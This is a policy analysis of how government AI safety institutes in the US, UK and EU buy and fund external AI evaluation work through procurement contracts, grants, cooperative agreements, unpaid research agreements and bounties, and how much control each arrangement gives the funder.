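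Open topics attracted younger firms, many of them in places like Silicon Valley, so the difference in outcomes might have been due to the applicants. Howell and colleagues tested this. Among 507 firms that had tried a conventional topic before applying to an open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, winners did better on patents when the topic was less specific. In the worst case they considered, hidden differences between firms could account for about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital. The 11.4-point estimate also has a wide margin of error, and one of the four authors worked for the Air Force. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole result.

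The Air Force used the same type of award for both, so the study is not evidence that grants work better than contracts. An institute can write an open call and still buy the work by contract. Openness seems to have helped because firms knew of useful technologies that the Air Force had not thought to ask for. Risk modelling and research on measurement are similar, since an institute may not know which dangers or methods it has missed. If an institute needs fifty tasks that fit an existing procedure, an open call could attract many clever proposals and still not produce those tasks. Howell and colleagues recognise this risk and also suggest a milder reform, in which agencies ask firms for information before writing a specification.

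Some of the Air Force's success depended on its size. Winners could apply for a second award, which averaged about $830,000, and then compete for much larger defence contracts, so investors could see a potential big customer. CAISI cannot afford anything comparable, so a small open award from it would probably attract less private effort.

The outcomes the Air Force study measured are also a poor match for evaluation work. A later defence contract is a reasonable sign that the military wanted what a firm offered, and the nearest equivalent for an evaluation would be an institute using the test regularly. Patents and venture capital have no good equivalent, because a secret test may never lead to a patent, and an evaluation company might attract investors by selling to the developers whose models it tests. Better measures, none of which the study used, would be whether a second team gets the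 same scores, how many loopholes models find in the scoring, and how long the test remains difficult.

### Grants, cooperative agreements and in-house expertise

Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2019), in *Public contracting for private innovation*, compared grants with cooperative agreements to learn when agencies choose to be closely involved in a project and whether their involvement helps. They combined data on US government research awards to companies with data on the technical expertise available at each government office.

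Agencies were more likely to choose a cooperative agreement for early-stage projects and when scientists at the local office knew the subject. Cooperative agreements also led to more patents than grants did, after adjustment for agencies' non-random choice between the two. The adjustment is needed because an agency may get involved in the projects it already expects to go well, though no statistical method can fully rule this out.

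The finding fits the theory of multitask incentives. If an agency cannot reward quality through the payment, it needs somebody who can recognise quality while the work is under way. For CAISI, a cooperative agreement's value would depend on which staff could work on it. Staff who have run cyber evaluations could notice that a university's tasks have a loophole, or are too easy for current models, while there is still time to fix them. If CAISI had nobody who understood virology, its involvement in a virology test would mostly add meetings, and a grant would probably produce the same test sooner.

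## How much control does a procurement contract give the buyer?

A procurement contract gives a government stronger legal powers over an evaluator than a grant, a cooperative agreement or a bounty. The government can specify the work, reject work that doesn't meet the specification and end the contract early. How useful these powers are depends on whether its staff can recognise poor work and whether it could find another supplier.

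### The buyer's powers, from specification to termination

The buyer can shape the work most cheaply when it writes the specification, before anyone bids. An institute that wants fifty tasks on self-copying can require each task to run in the institute's own software, give full marks to a reference solution, and give none to an agent that does nothing. If the institute leaves out a requirement, it will probably have to pay extra to add it later.

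The buyer then chooses a supplier using two sets of criteria. Selection criteria cover the bidder, including whether it is solvent and has done similar work. Award criteria compare the offers, and can also include marks for the people a bidder proposes to use. For work that is hard to specify, such as risk modelling, the choice of people may give the buyer more influence over the result than the specification does.

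Some contracts fix all the work at the start. Others set terms and a spending limit, and the buyer places orders as needs arise, each with its own task, price and deadline. If several suppliers hold the same agreement, the buyer needs a way to divide the orders. In one set of agreements, the European Central Bank (2026) normally follows a ranking of the contractors for eleven lots and holds a short competition among them for the twelfth.

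A buyer often owes nothing until it places an order. The US National Institutes of Health books hotel and meeting rooms for its grant reviewers under its *Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA) 2026-2027* (2025), which makes the government liable only for purchases it has authorised.

Acceptance is the buyer's formal agreement that the work meets the specification. Before accepting the work, the buyer can test it and make the supplier correct it without extra payment. Under the standard US terms for commercial services, the buyer can still demand corrections after acceptance, but it must do so within a reasonable time after it found the defect or should have found it. A wrong answer key is clearly a defect, but a task that every new model can solve is a defect only if the specification set a level of difficulty.

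Many US contracts let the government order changes within the general scope of the work without the supplier's consent, and the two sides settle the price afterwards. Under the standard US terms for commercial services, both sides must agree to a change in writing. British and EU rules generally require the buyer to hold a new competition if a change would make the contract substantially different, which protects firms that lost the original competition or never entered it.

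The buyer can terminate the contract if the supplier fails to do the work. US agencies can normally also terminate for convenience, which means ending the contract because they no longer want the work. Few private customers can do this so easily. The agency then pays for the work already done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected to make on the rest.

### The European Commission's six lots

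The Commission's tender for help in enforcing the AI Act, EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, covered nearly every kind of evaluation work. It was worth €9,080,000 in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission divided it into six lots that organisations could bid for separately.

| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.80 million |
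| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.00 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.80 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.20 million |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08 million |

Lots 1 to 5 share a list of tasks, though their scope varies. Contractors must run risk modelling workshops, build private tests, adapt public ones, write a reference procedure, and brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards. They must also provide what the European Commission called "ad hoc and on demand services for complex evaluations", such as red-teaming and uplift studies.

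The on-demand item gives the AI Office a good deal of control after signature, because the office can wait until a worrying model appears before deciding what to examine. The workshops add to this control. Their scenarios and thresholds guide the later tests, so AI Office staff can influence what the contractors build without having specified it in 2025.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the consortium that won Lot 1. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists its partners as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN expertise and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. The work is due to last three years. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for Lot 4 as a subcontractor.

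SecureBio (2026) says that its share of the work includes supplying existing evaluations such as its Virology Capabilities Test, writing new ones to fill gaps, and comparing models' performance with that of human experts. The Commission can inspect an existing test before relying on it, but has little say over its design.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is doing the work on sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis will also carry out ad hoc evaluations "as required".

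The budget limits how much the Commission can require. Lot 1 comes to €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 for each of the six organisations, and covers four classes of weapon. One laboratory uplift study with a few dozen volunteers could take up much of a year's budget. If the AI Office wanted several, it would have to cut other tasks or enlarge the contract. EU rules allow it to add services without a new tender only in limited cases, and generally by no more than half the original value, or €900,000 for Lot 1.

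### NIST's agreements for chemical and biological tests

NIST committed itself to much less in *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). It sought outside help on an "as needed basis" and proposed to buy it through basic ordering agreements, which set terms with several suppliers in advance so that the agency can place individual orders later.

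In August 2025, NIST announced five suppliers: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The agreements have a ceiling of $3 million and run for one year, with four one-year options to extend the ordering period. The suppliers range from Deloitte, a giant consultancy, to SecureBio, a small specialist non-profit. Signature Science (2025) offers laboratory uplift studies and red-teaming by experts in chemical and biological threats.

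A basic ordering agreement is not a contract in US law. Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA* explains that agencies use these agreements when they don't yet know what they will need, how much of it, or at what price. NIST does not have to order anything, and a supplier does not have to do any work until it accepts an order.

By December 2025, NIST had placed one order with SecureBio, for about $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling. It may have ordered more since then, or bought from the other four suppliers. NIST has a great deal of control over when it buys and from whom, but the low ceiling limits how much it can buy. If the ceiling covers all five suppliers together, as NIST's announcement suggests, it would allow an average of $120,000 per supplier per year over five years.

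NIST also used the period before the award to improve its specification. It amended the solicitation four times, mostly to answer bidders' questions, and the last amendment changed the statement of work and extended the deadline. Bidders had to do some rewriting when NIST made a change at that stage, but NIST would have had to negotiate the change after the award because it was buying the work as a commercial service.

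### The UK institute's research partner

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) specified far less when it sought a research partner for UK AISI. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms. Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a research non-profit, won the contract. DSIT bought through a dynamic purchasing system, a pre-approved supplier list that new firms can join at any time, so the bidders had already met its basic conditions.

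Because the published aim was so general, much depended on how marks were split between quality (70%), price (20%) and social value (10%), which covers wider benefits such as training or local jobs. Suppose one bidder scores 80 out of 100 for quality and charges £2.5 million, while another scores 65 and charges £2 million. Under a common formula, the lowest bid gets all 20 marks for price, and any other bid gets 20 times the lowest price divided by its own. Before social value is counted, the more expensive bidder has 56 + 16 = 72 marks and the cheaper one has 45.5 + 20 = 65.5. The 20% lower price adds four marks, enough to offset a quality gap of just under six points.

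DSIT estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million but awarded it at £5 million, and its notice did not explain the increase. The higher figure may cover more work than DSIT first planned, or it may be a ceiling that the institute does not expect to reach. A high ceiling would let the institute add work without reopening the competition, as long as bidders knew about the higher figure when they bid.

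The institute's control under the British contract therefore depends on how regularly its staff work with the partner. If they do so every week, they can redirect the partner's research long before anything is ready for formal acceptance. If they are too busy, the contract's general wording gives the partner almost as much freedom as a grant would.

### What the buyer needs to know

A buyer has to understand the work both to specify it and to decide whether to accept it. The institutes lack this knowledge, which is partly why they hire outsiders. When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, the unit responsible had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). NIST has used a fast-track hiring power to recruit people who can evaluate biological AI models, citing "a severe shortage of candidates".

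Some checks are easy to automate. An institute can run each task with a reference solution, with an empty answer and with an agent told to cheat. It cannot check the answer to a virology question that way, so it has to pay a virologist. If five of fifty questions have a wrong answer and the virologist checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about 69%. Checking twenty raises it to about 93%. These figures assume that the virologist recognises every wrong answer. An institute with no virologist of its own may have to hire one from the same few groups that write the questions.

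A buyer could guard against a weak red team by including a trial in the contract, in which the team first tests a model whose weaknesses the buyer already knows. If the team missed most of them, it would deserve little trust when it found nothing in a new model. The trial would take some of the team's time, and the known weaknesses might be easier to find than those in a new model.

Buyers can also ask firms for advice when they write the specification. In March 2025, NIST (2025) published a request for information about evaluations of software engineering and AI research skills. It listed the tasks it had in mind, from benchmarks to data on how long human experts need, and asked firms what else it should consider in setting its minimum requirements. Such a request takes little effort and can help a buyer avoid an obvious mistake. But firms have a reason to recommend what they already sell,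 and NIST would need some expertise of its own to notice when they do.

For test tasks and scaffolds, a procurement contract gives the buyer more control than the other funding options, because staff can write checks into the specification and enforce them. The legal power to reject bad work is much less useful for risk models and basic research, because the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether the work is bad. An institute with strong in-house researchers would probably have more influence over a university it funded and met every fortnight than over a contractor whose reports its staff had no time to read.

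### When there is nobody else to hire

A buyer's power to refuse work or terminate a contract also depends on having another supplier to turn to. In some fields of AI evaluation, the same few organizations work for several buyers. SecureBio works for both NIST and the European Commission. SaferAI is in the Commission's CBRN consortium, and UK AISI has hired it too. If the Commission rejected SecureBio's biological tests, it would have trouble finding an equally experienced replacement, and would lose months even if it found one.

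Two British direct awards, made without a competition, support the same conclusion. DSIT paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review UK AISI's risk assessment methods. In *Justification* (2025), DSIT gave its reason only as an "absence of competition for technical reasons". DSIT may well have been right that nobody else could do the review, but an outsider cannot tell from that phrase.

The other award, worth £720,000, went to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for work on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose secretariat UK AISI hosts. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) argued that Yoshua Bengio, whom ministers had appointed to chair the report, needed authority over its writers, so his institute, Mila, should employ them. DSIT had already given Mila a £200,000 contract for the previous edition, also without a competition, according to *International Scientific Report on Advanced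 AI Safety* (2024). Mila therefore got the work at least as much because ministers chose Bengio as because of any shortage of research institutes.

A much larger direct award is even weaker evidence about the market. In January 2026, DSIT chose the National Physical Laboratory to run a Centre for AI Measurement, for £10.5 million over four years excluding VAT. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) describes a programme of research on testing AI systems and support for firms that sell such tests. The government owns the laboratory, so it had reasons to choose the laboratory whether or not others could have done the work.

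The 18 bids for the research partner contract are good evidence that suppliers exist for broad work, but fewer outside specialists can do narrow work. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office selected 20 organisations for a July 2026 workshop on the requirements for external evaluators, based on their experience of evaluating models and the quality of their thinking on AI governance. Twenty would be enough bidders for a general contract, but only some of these organisations could write a test on dangerous viruses.

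An institute can protect itself a little by asking at every stage for working code, documentation and the records behind each answer, so that it could hand unfinished tasks to another team. This works less well for knowledge that exists only in an expert's head.

### Who can afford to bid

Bidding takes time, and losing bidders are usually not paid for it. If each of the 18 bidders for the British contract spent £15,000 on its proposal, they would have spent £270,000 in total. A bidder with an average chance of winning would need a surplus that large from each contract it won to break even over time. A large consultancy can build this into its prices, but a non-profit that charges only its costs has to raise the money elsewhere, usually from donors who would rather pay for research.

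The buyer may also cancel. When NIST invited bids for the chemical and biological work, it still needed some approvals under the government's cost-cutting programme. It reserved the right to cancel if it did not get them, without paying bidders for their bids.

Registration and experience requirements are further barriers. A firm must be on the US government's supplier register before an agency can consider it for an award, and NIST warned that registration could take several weeks. For the planned contract on AI research skills, NIST wanted organisations that had already evaluated advanced models and had technical staff with three to five years of experience in AI. Experience in using AI for related work did not count. These requirements are a reasonable way to screen out weak bidders, but they also exclude newly formed groups of excellent researchers.

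US programmes for small businesses can put non-profits at a further disadvantage. The government reserves some contracts for small businesses, which normally have to be organised for profit to qualify. In September 2025, NIST bought work on advanced AI models worth up to $2.1 million through an existing arrangement for cybersecurity and privacy support. It restricted the competition to small businesses and received two bids, according to HigherGov. A small non-profit could have taken part only as a subcontractor. NIST did not restrict its chemical and biological agreements in this way, so SecureBio and Battelle, both non-profits, could each win one.

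None of this keeps small organisations out altogether. Most bidders for the British contract, including the winner, were small or medium-sized, although that category includes firms with more than 200 employees. In the Commission's CBRN lot, specialists reduced the burden by bidding together, but this means the buyer deals mainly with the lead contractor and has only indirect control over the subcontractors.

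Making bidding easier is in an institute's own interest, because each qualified group that stays away leaves it with one fewer alternative if a supplier performs poorly. Asking all bidders for a two-page outline, then inviting full proposals from four or five, would avoid most of the wasted effort.

### Buying one order at a time

A buyer using procurement contracts does not have to specify everything at once. Suppose CAISI wants fifty questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Under its ordering agreements, it could buy ten first and run them on current models. If eight turned out to be too easy, it could specify harder questions in the next order, without changing an existing contract or paying for forty more questions it no longer wants.

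This reply is persuasive for work that can be divided into small pieces. It is stronger when there are several suppliers, because CAISI could order questions from SecureBio and pay Signature Science to check them. Frequent orders also give a supplier more reason to protect its reputation, if the buyer can spot bad work before placing the next order.

Ordering piece by piece also takes more of the buyer's time, because someone has to write, price and accept every order, and each one requires the expertise that the institute lacks. This approach suits test questions better than a three-year programme of risk modelling, in which later work depends on ideas that the same people developed earlier.

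The larger drawback is that a supplier cannot plan around orders that may never come. An order of $331,800 might pay for one or two specialists for a year, including overheads. A small non-profit that hires a virologist to fill the order has no assurance of a second one. If the virologist then leaves for an AI developer, the non-profit may turn down CAISI's next request.

A US agency can fix this with an indefinite-quantity contract, which also works through orders but binds both sides. The government must buy at least a stated minimum, and the supplier must fill further orders up to a stated maximum. If CAISI promised to buy at least $100,000 of work from each of its five suppliers, it would commit $500,000, or a sixth of its $3 million ceiling. It would have to buy that minimum even from a supplier it had come to distrust, but its suppliers could no longer refuse an urgent order.

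## How much say does government keep under a grant or a cooperative agreement?

A government that makes a grant decides which subject to fund, who gets the money, what they must report and whether to fund them again. The recipient normally decides how to do the work, whom to hire and what to conclude. Under a cooperative agreement, agency staff share some of the recipient's decisions. The detailed terms can change who decides what. For example, some British grants for AI research let the government redirect a project on its own authority. NIST cannot do this when it buys evaluations as a commercial service.

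### What a grant-maker controls

A funder has the most influence before it pays anything, because it writes the call for proposals. An institute interested in self-copying by AI models could invite proposals on any aspect of it, or only on whether success in a mock environment predicts success on real servers. The narrower call would bring fewer surprises and probably fewer applicants. The institute then chooses among the proposals it receives, and can turn down a good one because it already funds something similar.

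After that, its influence depends mainly on money. It can hold back an instalment until a report arrives, refuse to cover an expense or decline to renew the grant. The prospect of renewal may be the most effective of these, because a research group that hopes for a second grant will pay attention when a programme officer mentions which results were useful, even if the agreement doesn't require it to. But the funder usually cannot insist on a result.

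### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

UK AISI's first grant scheme gave recipients a good deal of freedom. It offered awards of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" safety, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI rather than making the models themselves safer. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* covered the launch in May 2024.

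*Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, described the scope of the grants as "deliberately broad". The institute wanted ideas about which parts of society AI might disrupt, and hoped to fund groups it had "little awareness of". An open call suits a funder in this position, as it suited the US Air Force.

Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the competition. Outside reviewers made the first cut, an expert panel assessed the remaining applications, and the institute made the final choice. The organisers also reserved the right to use partial randomisation in the first cut, which means drawing lots among some applications, typically those that reviewers cannot reliably tell apart. A lottery gives an unknown group the same chance as a famous one with a similar score, but it takes part of the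 decision away from the funder.

The AI Security Institute made the final choice of which projects to fund in its systemic safety grants, but only from a shortlist drawn up by outside reviewers. According to *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, more than 150 reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and 20 of those won awards. That is about a quarter of the shortlist and less than 7% of all applications.

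Project leaders had to work for a British organisation. Up to 30% of a grant (£60,000 of a £200,000 award) could go to partners abroad, and the British organisation had to pass on the money and check that the partner was eligible. A foreign partner could not take over if the British leader left. Researchers from McGill University and Mila joined an Oxford project on these terms, and a researcher from Queensland University of Technology joined a study of models that can work out where a photograph was taken. These rules gave the institute some foreign expertise without making it supervise anyone abroad, but a foreign group with an excellent idea still needed a British host.

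Recipients had to send quarterly updates, attend regular meetings with programme officers and present unfinished work. They also had to report any departure of more than 5% from the year's spending plan (£10,000 on a one-year grant of £200,000). The institute and its partners could suspend payment if the performance data were late or unacceptable. They ruled out extensions in nearly all cases, so a team that fell behind had to drop part of its plan or find the extra money itself. These rules let the institute see results early and stop a neglected project, but gave it little power to make a competent team study something else.

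The broad call produced varied projects, covering AI in judicial decisions, training for people who work with autonomous ships, risks to telecom networks and the privacy of wearable devices. Only a few set out to evaluate AI systems directly. An Oxford team proposed evaluations and certification for agents that operate a computer, and Yali Du at King's College London proposed to evaluate how groups of AI agents cooperate. This would be a reasonable result for an institute that wanted to learn where trouble might arise, but not for one that needed new tests. Recipients own their results but must release any software under an open-source licence, so the scheme would also not suit private tests.

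The AI Security Institute's success criteria for the first phase were to identify promising directions for larger grants in a second phase and to give recipients a shared understanding of the field. In the first half of 2025, the institute's *Grants* still listed all 20 projects as under way. Their value is harder to judge than that of a delivery of test tasks, because nobody specified a product, and a finding that some risk is smaller than feared could be as useful as a new tool.

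### How the Alignment Project chooses and shapes research

UK AISI became more involved in its later schemes. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security, and gave each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor" from the institute's staff. The Alignment Project, which opened that July, used the same idea on a larger scale.

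The project funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, so it mostly supports ways to make models safer rather than tests of them. It is still the best British example of a closely supervised grant, and an evaluation scheme could use the same terms.

The project began with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average award was therefore about £450,000, more than twice the maximum under the systemic scheme. The winners include LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio that is designing an AI system with more transparent reasoning, and economists at Yale and MIT who study rules and incentives for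 controlling AI. The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

The AI Security Institute also promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Recipients who had planned to apply again had no claim against the institute.

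The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project but shares control with the other funders, which include Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. Instead of a grant, for-profit companies may receive an investment in return for shares, which gives the investor an owner's rights in the company.

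The AI Security Institute's own researchers have the most influence while applicants are still writing. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), research sponsors review the short first proposals, and a sponsor then works with each shortlisted applicant on the scope, methods, risks and budget. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the finished proposals, so that nobody judges a plan they helped to write, and a selection board makes the decision.

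In the systemic scheme, outsiders drew up the shortlist and the institute chose from it. In the Alignment Project, the institute's researchers do much of the shortlisting, and people who did not work on the proposals judge them at the end. Shortlisting decided the outcome for most applicants. About 59% of the Alignment Project's shortlisted proposals won funding, compared with 24% in the systemic scheme. The larger budget and the sponsors' help may each explain some of the difference.

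### The government's powers once the work starts

DSIT's model agreement, which covers the Alignment Project grants that the department funds itself, gives recipients little formal freedom. Recipients may not change the funded activities, but DSIT may change their scope or the size of the grant with reasonable written notice. DSIT reviews each grant monthly, and after a review it can raise or cut the funding, redefine the performance measures, require remedial work or end the agreement. Applicants typically cannot negotiate these terms.

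The payment schedule gives DSIT further leverage. DSIT pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has done the work and covered the costs. The recipient claims for the first month about two weeks into the second, and DSIT pays up to 30 days after it approves the claim. On a project that costs £50,000 a month, the recipient could have spent £125,000 before the first payment arrives, even if DSIT approves the claim immediately. A university can afford to wait, but a small non-profit might not be able to. DSIT considers paying in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

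If DSIT considers progress unsatisfactory, it can stop paying and demand back some or all of what it has paid. It must first give the recipient a chance to correct any fault it thinks the recipient can correct.

On paper, this gives government more control than many contracts do. If a new model made a grant-holder's test tasks too easy, DSIT could require harder ones by notice, while NIST would need the supplier's agreement under a commercial services contract. The power is weaker in practice, because the recipient can leave on 30 working days' notice, and researchers who think the new plan is wrong are unlikely to carry it out well. Using it also carries a legal risk, because the more DSIT steers a project towards tests for its own use, the more the grant looks like a purchase that should have gone through procurement.

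The agreement does not let DSIT choose the researchers or approve their conclusions. A sponsor who disagrees with a method can argue against it on a monthly call, where a sound technical argument will probably be more persuasive than citing the agreement. If each monthly review took half a day, including reading, 60 projects would need 30 working days a month, or about one and a half full-time researchers. An institute short of experts would struggle to spare that time and might end up checking paperwork rather than the research itself.

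### When agency staff join the project

In its 1978 guidance on the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act, the White House budget office gave examples of the "substantial involvement" that calls for a cooperative agreement. An agency might approve one stage before the next begins, help choose key staff, approve subcontracts or work alongside the recipient's researchers. It might also be able to halt an activity immediately if the work missed detailed specifications.

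NIST has used cooperative agreements in another field of measurement. From 2015, it funded a centre for forensic statistics led by Iowa State University. The centre works on problems such as how strongly the marks on two bullets suggest that both were fired from the same gun. NIST has forensic scientists, so it could contribute expertise as well as money.

NIST's AI centre at Carnegie Mellon University looks like a closer precedent, but it is probably funded by a grant. NIST awarded $6 million in September 2024 for the AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center, which Carnegie Mellon describes as a joint centre for testing and evaluating modern AI. Pennsylvania Business Report's *Carnegie Mellon University receives $6M for AI research* calls the award a grant. Journalists use that word loosely, but the award number in Carnegie Mellon's *AIMSEC / NIST Acknowledgements*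 also suggests a grant. It starts with 60NANB, as NIST grant numbers usually do, while the numbers of Iowa State's agreements start with 70NANB. A university can collaborate closely with an agency under a grant, but the agency has no formal share in the decisions.

It is less clear what legal form NIST used for its two AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. By August 2026, according to NIST, one centre had started a project to increase drone production tenfold in two years. The other works on AI agents that detect and repair cyber attacks. When NIST announced $20 million for the centres in December 2025, it called the arrangement an award, an agreement and a partnership. It also cited MITRE's experience of operating federally funded research and development centres, which agencies normally pay for by contract, so this may be a purchase. Words like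 "partnership" give little indication of who can overrule whom. NIST was more precise when it sought applicants for a new manufacturing institute. It said it intended to use an "other transaction" and explicitly ruled out a grant, a cooperative agreement and a CRADA.

Suppose CAISI and a university used a cooperative agreement to develop a public set of tasks on self-copying. The award would normally set out CAISI's role. It might let CAISI approve the list of scenarios before the university writes any tasks, and run each batch of tasks on current models before the university starts the next. The university would hire the programmers, design the scoring and write the paper.

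CAISI would have to keep the project focused on its public purpose. HUD lost its case because it used cooperative agreements to get its own work done, and sending staff to meetings would not have changed the result. CAISI would also need staff who know the subject, as research by Bruce and colleagues suggests, and who have time for the projects. One day a week on each of ten projects would occupy two full-time researchers, which is a lot for a small centre.

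Britain has no separate legal form for cooperative agreements, and DSIT's Alignment Project grants are the nearest equivalent. A sponsor from the institute helps to shape the plan and normally speaks to the researchers every month. DSIT can also change the scope by notice, which arguably gives it more control than an agency has under a typical cooperative agreement, where the two sides settle the agency's role at the start.

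### Unpaid agreements

Through a CRADA, a government can get things that evaluators might not sell. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. OpenMined contributes PySyft, its software for running computations on data that the person running them cannot see. For example, an evaluator could send code to a company's server, and the company could approve it and return only the scores. CAISI contributes its experience of testing models and its role in writing federal guidance. If the method works, the government could start using OpenMined's software in its own AI tests.

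CAISI has used unpaid agreements widely. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon among the partners that had signed CRADAs or data agreements. These agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks and to proprietary data on how AI is spreading through the economy, and let it share benchmarks it has improved. SecureBio is also a paid supplier, so CAISI might get an existing test from it under the unpaid agreement and pay it to write new questions.

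The NIST AI consortium, which had more than 290 member organisations in March 2026, applies this model to a much larger group. Govly's *NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium* (2026) summarises a May 2026 notice in which NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and invited new members. New members sign a CRADA, or another agreement if the law prevents them from signing one, and NIST expects them to contribute expertise, products, data or models. In return, they can work with NIST's scientists and help develop standards that may later affect their own business.

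NIST chooses the subjects and the members, but if a member contributes less than expected, it can do little except stop sharing its own staff and data. A developer might send an engineer to every meeting on a standard that affects its products but send nobody to a project on checking answer keys. Unpaid agreements work best when both sides already want the same thing, and they are a poor way to get a set number of tasks by a deadline.

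| Arrangement | Who shapes the plan | Contact during the work | Government's main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | The applicants | Regular meetings and quarterly updates | Suspending payment |
| Alignment Project grants from DSIT | The applicants, with help from a research sponsor | Usually monthly calls, plus monthly reviews | Changing the scope, ending the grant or reclaiming money |
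| US cooperative agreement | The recipient and the agency | Joint work, as the award describes | Refusing to approve the next stage or ending the award |
| CRADA | Both partners | Joint work | Withdrawing its own staff, data or facilities |

### How secure is a grant?

Grants can give researchers security, because a university that expects three years of funding can hire for three years. In the United States, that security has become much weaker. Agencies could once normally end a grant early only if the recipient broke its terms, gave some other cause or agreed to stop. In 2020, the White House budget office also let agencies end awards that no longer served the programme's goals or the agency's priorities. Since a revision in October 2024, their power to do so has depended on the award's terms. In 2025, agencies including the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation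 ended thousands of research grants, many because priorities had changed.

President Trump went further on 7 August 2025 with Executive Order 14332, which has political appointees review new funding calls and discretionary awards (those for which the agency chooses the recipients). Peer reviewers can still advise, but the appointees must not routinely defer to them. The order also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to reserve the right to terminate discretionary awards for convenience, as they can with contracts. Recipients must give a written explanation each time they withdraw grant money.

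Recipients also have a harder time challenging terminations in court. Later that month, in a dispute over grants from the National Institutes of Health, a narrow majority of the Supreme Court concluded that such challenges probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant, and a laboratory that wins damages two years later may already have lost its staff.

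A cooperative agreement protects an evaluator from termination no better than a grant does, because the same government-wide rules on federal awards cover both. An evaluator might be safer with a contract, because contractors have long had standard procedures for settling what the government owes them after a termination for convenience, while it is still unclear how courts will treat grant-holders' claims.

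CAISI's work on cyber attacks and weapons is probably less exposed than most research, since the administration has asked NIST to expand its national security evaluations. A project on misinformation would be at greater risk, because the same slides from March 2026 list an instruction to remove references to misinformation and diversity from NIST's framework for managing AI risks. If a university won a three-year grant in 2024 to measure how readily models spread false claims, its project could have fallen outside the agency's priorities within a year, even with the same methods and staff.

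British grant terms offer recipients no more security. DSIT's standard terms give three months' notice of termination for convenience, but the Alignment Project's agreement cuts this to 30 working days, or about six weeks. DSIT also accepts no liability for the cost of dismissing staff. If a university hired a researcher for a year and DSIT gave notice after three months, the university would have to cover more than seven months' salary or end the job early.

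DSIT has a reason to use this power sparingly, because good researchers would stop applying if it cancelled projects arbitrarily. The Alignment Project received 800 applications, which suggests that the notice period deterred few researchers. But the institute recommends that the projects it funds directly last only four to six months, so most applicants had little long-term security to lose. An evaluator that needs to keep a specialist team together for years would now benefit more from a multi-year contract with a guaranteed minimum of work than from a grant that the funder can end with six weeks' notice.

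## What can a bounty buy?

An evaluator who enters a bounty has even less security than one with a grant, because rejected work earns nothing. The institute can get work from people it has never heard of, but separating the good entries from the bad can take more staff time than managing a single contractor.

### The UK institute's bounty for tests and scaffolds

In November 2024, UK AISI offered a bounty for scaffolds and for tests of dangerous autonomous behaviour, such as self-copying. Entrants first submitted a design for a test or a proposal for a scaffold, and a member of the institute's technical staff reviewed each submission. UK AISI extended the deadline for this stage by two weeks because more people were interested than it had expected.

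Entrants whose designs passed received £2,000 for computing and had until mid-March 2025 at the latest to build the tests. Staff gave feedback during development and offered to match people who had similar ideas. If the finished test met the criteria, the institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or about £3,000 to £15,000 per test, with more for exceptional work. Those totals equal 30 hours at the lower rate and 75 hours at the higher rate.

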